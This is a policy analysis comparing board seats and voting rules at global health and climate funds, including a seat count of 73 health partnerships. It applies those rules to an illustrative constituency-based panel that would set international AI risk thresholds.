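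The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, divides its board equally between developed and developing countries. At first it relied on consensus, which let any member hold up a decision. It later added a voting procedure for when consensus fails.

Voting removes a single objector's power to block a decision, but an equal split still lets either half block a motion if all its members oppose it. Suppose a board has 24 members, 12 from each side, and nobody else votes. If all 12 developing-country members oppose a motion, it can get at most 12 votes, so it fails under any rule that requires more than half. GCERF also has equal numbers of donors and implementing countries, but three other members vote too, so neither side can block a motion alone when everyone attends.

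The required majority and the way the board counts votes determine how united a side has to be. The table compares three possible voting rules for such a board.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Members of one side needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Two thirds of all 24 | 16 | 9 |
| Two thirds of each side | 8 from each | 5 |

If a board with equal seats decides by simple majority, one developing country that changes its mind, perhaps because a donor has offered it something, can end the others' veto. If the board counts each side separately and requires two thirds of each, seven of the 12 developing countries can change their minds without ending the veto. Equal seats alone therefore protect developing countries less than the double majority does, though the two kinds of board have similar membership lists.

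The Green Climate Fund has also given its board members access to fundraising talks. In 2026 the board decided to start raising funds for 2028–2031 and to open the meetings to all board members and all potential contributors (Green Climate Fund, *Board decisions*). Developing-country members can then hear what donors want before the donors pledge. They still cannot make anyone pledge more, but they may learn early about conditions that the board would otherwise see only in a finished deal.

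The Climate Investment Funds (CIF), a separate group of funds, also give contributor and recipient countries equal numbers of decision-making members on each of their two main committees, and one country from each side co-chairs. Civil society, Indigenous peoples and the private sector attend as observers but can't vote, unlike the NGOs and companies on the Global Fund's board. CIF's recipient countries therefore don't need to win these groups over, but they can find voting allies only among themselves and the contributors.

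### Who sits on 73 health partnerships

Few health partnerships appear to give poorer countries as many board seats as these funds do, based on Shipton's (2025) examination of 73 partnership boards in *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance*. The 73 include Gavi, the Global Fund, the Global Financing Facility and the Pandemic Fund.

Shipton began with 265 candidate partnerships and kept those that were active, had an explicit health goal, worked across several countries and had a governing body with both public and private members. In mid-2024 Shipton recorded who held each seat and, for most kinds of member, the income level of their country. Excluding observers and the partnerships' own staff, there were 1,001 seats, held by 630 governments, organisations and individuals.

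Representatives from high-income countries held 69 per cent of the seats, or 556 of 811, according to Shipton. That count excludes 190 seats held by international organisations, industry associations and other partnerships, which have no single income level. High-income members held about 56 per cent of all 1,001 seats.

Shipton compares this with the World Health Organization, where each member state has one vote, so low- and middle-income countries have a majority, at least in theory. These poorer countries seem to have less influence over decisions in the partnerships, and high-income countries seem to have more.

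Only states vote at the World Health Organization, so the fairest comparison is with the seats that governments hold in the partnerships. Low- and middle-income governments held 116 of those 286 seats, or 41 per cent, and low-income governments held only 18. The 41 per cent is still a minority, but it is higher than the 31 per cent that all members from low- and middle-income countries, including governments, held among seats classified by income level. Shipton's finding therefore also holds for government seats alone, though the gap is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

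Winning a majority vote at the World Health Organization may also give countries less power than it appears to. Donors earmark much of what they give the organization, and its regular membership fees are too low to pay for everything its members vote for, so a measure can pass and then go unfunded. In November 2024 the organization held its first investment round, a way of raising money that resembles a replenishment. Shipton warns that this could weaken the influence of countries that do not donate.

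The main limit of the dataset, which Shipton acknowledges, is that it infers influence from seats. A seat count doesn't show alliances on a board or who changes a decision, and it doesn't reflect voting rules. If GCERF had kept its two groups, the same people in the same seats could have had much more power to block a motion, but the seat count would have been the same. The count also gives Gavi's nine unaffiliated members the same weight as nine ministers.

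Shipton recorded the country of the person or organisation on the board, so a seat shared by 22 African countries probably counts as one South African seat. This would make the other 21 countries look absent and could place a mostly poorer constituency in a higher income group. Counting seats also gives a place on a small research network the same weight as one on the board of the Global Fund, which distributes billions of dollars.

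The count also covers only one point in time, mid-2024. The United States then sat on 20 of the 73 boards, more than any other government, but it has since lost its seat at Gavi. A count from one date cannot show that poorer countries lost influence over time, although Shipton concludes that the move from the World Health Organization to partnerships contributed to such a loss. Earlier counts of the same boards would strengthen that claim.

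Two of the findings help show how common parts of the Global Fund's design are. Communities affected by a health problem held only 19 of the 1,001 seats, so the Global Fund's communities seat remains unusual. About 63 per cent of the partnerships had a host instead of their own legal identity, and the World Bank hosted five of them.

### A veto that nobody held yet

Equal numbers of seats for the two sides seem to be the easiest part of the design to keep, and GCERF and both climate funds have them. Counting each side's votes separately, which lets a few countries veto a decision, is easier to lose, and GCERF dropped it before any other important feature. The Global Financing Facility limits the vote itself, while CIF has equal seats for states but no votes for civil society. Neither is known to have started from the Global Fund's rules, so only GCERF shows the order in which a fund that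 copies the design drops its features.

GCERF's case is also useful because no donor is on record as demanding the change to a simple majority. Some donors may well have preferred it, but the only documented reason is that the staff wanted a simpler rule. The implementing countries had not yet sat on the board or used a veto, so they had little reason to notice that they were giving one up.

Rivers proposed abolishing the Global Fund's double majority after the board had used it for a decade, and four implementers could presumably have blocked the proposal. At GCERF, the veto existed only in a framework without legal force, so its holders could not use it to block its removal. Non-developing states that wanted a separate count of their votes on an AI panel would have to put it in the founding agreement, before anyone hired a secretariat to draft the rules.

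## A constituency-based panel for AI risk thresholds

Several published proposals would give an AI body a board like Gavi's or the Global Fund's, but only to distribute money, computing power or access to AI. No known proposal uses such a board, or grouped seats, to set AI risk thresholds. The 20-seat panel described below therefore only illustrates how the funds' rules might work for this purpose.

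### What others have proposed

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four international bodies that might help to govern AI. It used Gavi and the Global Fund as models for one of them, a partnership of governments and companies that would bring advanced AI to societies without it. It assigned safety standards to a separate organisation, which it compared to the bodies that set rules on civil aviation, nuclear energy and money laundering.

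*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from late 2024 or early 2025 by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, also proposes an alliance modeled on Gavi. The alliance would share computing power with countries that cannot afford enough of their own. Governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society would govern it together, and countries would pay more of the cost as they grew richer. The draft praises Gavi's board for hearing everyone but does not specify how the alliance would divide its votes.

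The UN Secretary-General's July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, describes a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to help the least equipped countries acquire skills, data and computing power. In one passage, it draws on the Global Fund to suggest a board of different stakeholders with "balanced representation". In another, it suggests a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including beneficiaries, with an advisory group for smaller donors and civil society. Under this second arrangement, civil society would have much less power than it has at the Global Fund. In February 2026 the Secretary-General gave $3 billion as the target, according to UN India.

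Like the health funds, these proposals give countries something they want. A risk threshold, by contrast, restricts developers, so the states that host them have a reason not to take part.

The proposals that do deal with limits on AI have quite different governing bodies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until that is safe. An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could later admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so that the treaty can adapt quickly, which is a serious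 argument against a panel on which 183 states share seats.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers AI chips with a built-in processor that could enforce agreed rules. It discusses letting a supermajority approve new rules instead of requiring named approvers to agree. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) suggests a common framework for testing frontier models, developed with the UN's scientific panel. Such a framework could give non-developing states some say over the tests, but someone would still have to decide which results should stop a release.

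### What non-developing states can withhold

According to the Developing Country NGO Delegation, the Global Fund's founders designed its board for equality between those who give most of the money and those who run the programmes. The two sides need each other. A donor that wants fewer malaria deaths needs Nigerian clinics to hand out bed nets, and the clinics need somebody to pay for the nets. If the board cannot agree, the money stays unspent and the donors do not get the results they want.

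Under present arrangements, a state that hosts AI developers can let them train a model without anyone else's consent, so developers would continue training models if a panel failed to agree. An equal split of votes would therefore copy the Global Fund's rule without the mutual dependence that supports it. Developer states would have little reason to accept that split unless non-developing states could withhold something developer states wanted.

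Access to their markets is probably the most useful leverage non-developing states have. The European Union already uses its market to impose duties on developers based elsewhere. The UN report says that even the leading AI countries need "interoperable international markets", as well as varied data, to keep innovating. But a small country that shuts out a model may hurt its own hospitals and companies more than it hurts the developer. If the countries sharing a seat agreed to act as one market, their threat to shut out a model would be more credible.

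Data-centre sites look less useful. ITS Rio cites a figure that half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, are in the United States and China. But those two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the top AI supercomputers, so the sites elsewhere are probably more important for serving customers than for training frontier models. ITS Rio also reports that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models is in a developing country. If a government refused to host a data centre, the developer might build it in a neighbouring country instead.

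Minerals are an uncertain source of leverage. A mining country that stopped exports would lose income immediately, while chip makers might have stockpiles or other suppliers. Countries later in the supply chain seem better placed. Ho and colleagues note that the Netherlands and Japan, like the United States, have used export controls to keep certain AI chips or chip-making equipment from China. The Netherlands hosts no frontier developer, so its controls show that a non-developing state can restrict what developers can build. However, it can do this because of a rare industry that Sierra Leone lacks.

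Non-developing states could also refuse to recognise a threshold as legitimate, and powerful states sometimes care about such recognition. The United States could have set up a communications satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to Intelsat for the public-relations benefits of an international organisation. The example comes from *lit review of some international organisations*, which the research group Forethought also published as *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*.

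The Council of Europe's AI convention suggests that recognition has limits. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but none had signed by July 2025, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Sixteen other countries did sign. No African state took part in the negotiations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The convention's supporters may have wanted more signatures, but they could go ahead without them.

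Developer states would need more help if they wanted to stop others from catching up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would therefore need access to many countries that host no frontier developer today, and those countries could ask for votes in return. Their leverage may be weaker than it first appears, because Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to win over most of them with influence and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where necessary.

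### Who would share a seat

If ten of the UN's 193 member states count as hosts of frontier developers, 183 do not. If these 183 shared seven seats, as developing-country governments do at the Global Fund, each seat would represent about 26 states. The two African constituencies there have 22 and 24 states and already find it hard to consult everyone.

Ten hosts is a high estimate. If only the United States and China qualified, 27 states would share each seat, so the definition of a host has little effect on how crowded the seats are. It matters more to countries near the boundary. France, where Mistral AI is based, could plausibly belong in either group, and its position on thresholds might depend on which one it joined.

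Regions would be the simplest way to group the 183. The African Union already has an AI strategy, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a guide to AI governance. Both documents appear in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of AI governance bodies. Both organisations could help their members agree on a position. Sub-Saharan Africa's 46 countries would fill just under two of the seven seats, so Africa would have about as many seats as it has at the Global Fund. But neighbours can have very different interests. Singapore may worry about losing access to the best models, while Laos may have few people trained to use them.

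Income would separate those two countries, but it is a poor guide to how a country uses AI. The UN report's five tiers of "AI maturity" might work better. They range from countries with almost no computing power, data or expertise to those that develop leading models. But countries would sometimes change tiers, and each change could upset the balance between seats.

The same report counts 92 UN members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island developing countries. Presumably none of them hosts a frontier developer. If they shared four of the seven seats, with 23 states to a seat, they could block any motion under the Global Fund's rule without a richer country's support. The other 91 states without a frontier developer would share three seats, with about 30 to a seat, and would probably object. The vulnerable states would also need help to use their veto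 well. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

Exposure to harm is in principle the fairest basis for constituencies, since a threshold exists to prevent harm. But a country might be highly exposed to one risk and not to another, so the panel would need different constituencies for each threshold. Cyberattacks threaten countries whose banks and power grids depend on networked software, while an engineered disease might do most damage where hospitals are weak. The panel would probably do better to start with regional constituencies and reserve one or two of the seven seats for vulnerable states from any region.

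### How 20 votes would work

In this illustration, the developer group has ten votes, with eight for the ten host states and two for AI companies. The non-developer group also has ten, with seven for the 183 other states and three for civil society.

With everyone present, a double majority would again require seven votes from each group, while two thirds of a single pool would require 14 votes from either group. The table shows two motions that pass in a single pool but fail under a double majority.

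| Motion | Developer-group votes in favour | Non-developer-group votes in favour | Total | Two thirds of one pool | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a threshold | 5 | 10 | 15 | Passes | Fails |
| Loosen a threshold | 10 | 6 | 16 | Passes | Fails |

The double majority lets the non-developer group block a looser threshold with four votes instead of the seven it would need in a single pool. But if all ten of its members want a tighter threshold, they need seven votes from the developer group instead of four. Non-developing states should therefore prefer the double majority only if the threshold they start with is worth keeping.

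The double majority also makes any decision harder to reach. One way to compare the rules is to suppose that every seat votes independently, with the same chance of voting yes. The chance that a motion passes is then:

| Rule | Each seat has a 50% chance of voting yes | Each seat has an 80% chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Double majority | 3.0% | 77% |
| Two thirds of one pool | 5.8% | 91% |
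| Simple majority of one pool | 41% | 99.7% |

If each seat is equally likely to vote yes or no, a group of ten produces at least seven yes votes 17.2 per cent of the time. The double majority requires both groups to reach seven, which happens 3.0 per cent of the time (17.2 per cent of 17.2 per cent). Even when each seat is 80 per cent likely to support a motion, nearly one in four motions fails.

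These figures show only how much more agreement the double majority requires. They do not predict how a real panel would behave, because governments do not vote at random, members of the same group often want the same thing, and most bargaining would take place before a vote.

### The cost of delay

The Global Fund (2022) Bylaws require the board to meet at least twice a year. If an AI panel kept to that minimum, one failed vote could leave a threshold unchanged for six months. A six-month delay might not matter much for a three-year health grant, but a frontier model could gain a dangerous capability in that time.

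Thresholds based on computation would also weaken over time, even if nobody voted to loosen them. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, though the rate may have changed since then. A tenfold fall over two years is a fall of about 3.2 times in one year. At that rate, if the panel set a limit of 10²⁵ operations and then failed to agree on a new one for a year, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations when the panel set it.

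The double majority is therefore less protective than it seems. Four non-developer members could stop the panel from raising the limit, but an unchanged limit would still become less strict every month. Keeping it equally strict would require lowering it, which takes seven votes from the developer group.

The panel could avoid this by putting a timetable in its founding agreement. The limit might fall by a fixed amount every six months unless both groups voted to stop it. Four non-developer members could then keep the limit falling on schedule without the developer group's votes. Aarne and Petrie discuss a related idea for their rule-enforcing chips, in which updates expire and the chips fall back on a baseline set of rules.

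Agreeing on even the first limit might be difficult. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid training above 10²⁴. The highest of these thresholds is 100 times the lowest, although they are not direct alternatives because they trigger different duties.

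A threshold based on capability would not weaken in the same way, because a model that can break into a hardened browser counts as dangerous however cheaply its developer trained it. The tests could still become outdated, so the panel would need a quick way to replace them.

The panel would also need a way to respond between meetings. The Global Fund's chair and vice-chair can act together on urgent matters, but must tell the board immediately and explain the urgency. An AI panel might allow either its chair or its vice-chair to delay a release for two weeks while members arranged a vote. The limit would need to be short, since the power could otherwise be used to hold back a competitor.

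### Whose veto matters

The same four votes can block a model's release or allow it, depending on the default. The table compares two defaults under a double majority.

| Default | Motion the panel has to pass | What happens if four members of either group block it |
|---|---|---|
| No release without the panel's clearance | Clear the model | The developer cannot release it |
| Developers may release unless the panel forbids it | Forbid the release | The developer can release it |

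Under the first default, four members of the non-developer group can use their veto to delay a model until the developer adds safeguards or offers better evidence. Under the second, the veto is useful mainly to the developer group, because four of its members can protect a release that everyone else opposes. Non-developing states could then have half the votes and still be unable to stop a release. If they had to choose, they should probably accept fewer seats in return for the first default, provided they kept enough votes to block a clearance.

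The first default also has drawbacks. Every model the panel fails to clear stays unavailable to countries that might want it for defence or medicine. Members of the developer group could also block a clearance, perhaps to delay a rival's product. If four host states distrusted a Chinese model for reasons unrelated to its safety, they could keep it off the market.

A panel could set different defaults for different models. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding training above 10²⁴ operations, requiring approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allowing anything smaller without approval. These limits are very strict, since they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. But a panel could use the same three tiers with higher limits, so that it had to vote only on models that might be dangerous.

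The panel could also borrow the Global Fund's no-objection rule for refusals. Independent testers would examine each model, and if they advised against release, the refusal would stand unless four members of each group objected.

If those objections were enough to clear the model, eight of the 20 members could overrule the testers, even though an ordinary motion to clear a model needs 14 votes. It would be safer if the objections only sent the refusal to a full meeting, where clearance would still need seven votes from each group.

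This arrangement suits delegations with few staff. A delegate who had not managed to consult 26 governments in time could stay silent, and the refusal would stand. Clearing a model, however, should require members to cast votes. If the testers recommended clearance and the panel used the Global Fund's ordinary no-objection rule, the model would go ahead unless four members of one group objected. An overworked delegation could then help to approve a model it had never considered.

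A rule about releases would also come too late to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. For the most dangerous capabilities, the panel would need a threshold that applied to training and testing as well.

### Would developer states join?

The United States has already objected to a UN panel that can only summarise research, so it would probably reject one that could delay its companies' products. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) observes that governments and companies have not agreed on who should set safeguards for AI. The International Seabed Authority is a discouraging precedent. Governments set it up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, but without weighted voting it failed to bring in the United States, according to Forethought's review.

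Weighted votes might make an AI panel more attractive to the United States. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes Rapkin and Strand's earlier proposal that International Monetary Fund decisions require a majority of member states as well as a majority of weighted votes. An AI panel could similarly weight votes in the developer group and leave them equal in the other group.

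The United States and China would struggle to agree on voting weights. If votes in the developer group were proportional to computing power, the United States would have about 75 per cent and could pass or block any motion there by itself. China, with about 15 per cent, could do neither and would have little reason to join. Giving each country a veto would be more balanced, but if no model could be released without clearance, each could block the other's models. Both might accept that if each feared the other's progress more than it valued its own, which is roughly the situation in which the treaty by Scher and colleagues would make sense.

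The panel might also start without one or both of them. Non-developing states could agree to admit only models that the panel had cleared, so a developer would have to follow the panel's thresholds or lose those customers. This would work better if large markets such as the European Union took part. The agreement could not stop a developer from training a dangerous model at home, and the 183 states would have to keep to it even when the newest model was useful to them. Excluding a host state that refused to cooperate would add little pressure, since the United States won concessions from Gavi after losing its seat.

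A panel without the United States or China could also face a competitor. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* examines a new organisation that China initiated and contrasts bodies open to every state with clubs of like-minded states, which accept a smaller membership to stay cohesive. If a club set looser thresholds and offered its members better access to AI, some non-developing states might prefer it. The panel would need to offer them more than votes, such as shared test results or help defending their networks.

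### Should states vote on technical questions?

A vote cannot establish whether a model can find unknown flaws in a browser. Delegates with little technical knowledge might also reject good evidence because it was inconvenient, and a panel that got such questions wrong would soon lose developers' respect.

Setting a risk threshold involves two decisions. The first is about what a model does, which testers can measure. The second is about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. OpenAI made both decisions about Astra, but technical knowledge alone could settle only the first. The Global Fund separates the two kinds of decision. Its Technical Review Panel advises on applications, and its board decides on them.

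The division is less clear in practice because the choice of tests can determine the result. A weak test might make a dangerous model look safe. The panel could reduce this problem by approving the tests and passing scores before it knew which model was to be tested, much as the Global Fund's board agreed in advance on the steps for choosing an Executive Director.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a political body, an advisory council, approve the UN panel's scientific report by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if necessary. It acknowledged that this might differ from the practice of scientific panels such as the one on climate change, but argued that the AI panel would cover a much broader range of issues. For thresholds, it seems better to let the testers publish their findings without a vote, so that everyone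 could see if the constituency-based panel cleared a model against their advice.

### Could states sell their votes?

A host state could offer computing power, aid or early access to a model in return for votes to clear it. The offer might be tempting, because governments put capacity-building ahead of safety in their submissions to the first UN Dialogue. The host also might not have to offer much, since it would need to persuade only the delegate who casts a constituency's vote, and the other 25 governments might never hear of the deal.

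The double majority makes this kind of trade harder. If all ten members of the developer group support a clearance, they need four more votes in a single pool, but seven from the non-developer group under the double majority. The double majority offers no such protection if developers may release models unless the panel forbids it, because the developer group can then block a prohibition with four of its own votes and has no reason to trade for others.

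Trading votes can be legitimate. A country that lacks doctors may reasonably accept more risk from a model that helps its nurses, and a richer country has no obvious right to forbid the bargain. But the risk may fall on countries that got nothing from the deal. Constituencies could make such deals harder to hide by publishing each government's position before their delegate votes and requiring the delegate to follow the majority.

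Separating the thresholds from the money would also help. Ho and colleagues put access to AI and safety standards in different organisations, so a host state could not easily trade one for the other in the same meeting. But they also suggest that sharing access to AI could persuade states to join a system of rules. If the panel offered only restrictions, many non-developing states might not think a twenty-sixth of a seat was worth the work. A reasonable compromise would be to promise all members the same access when they joined, however they later voted.
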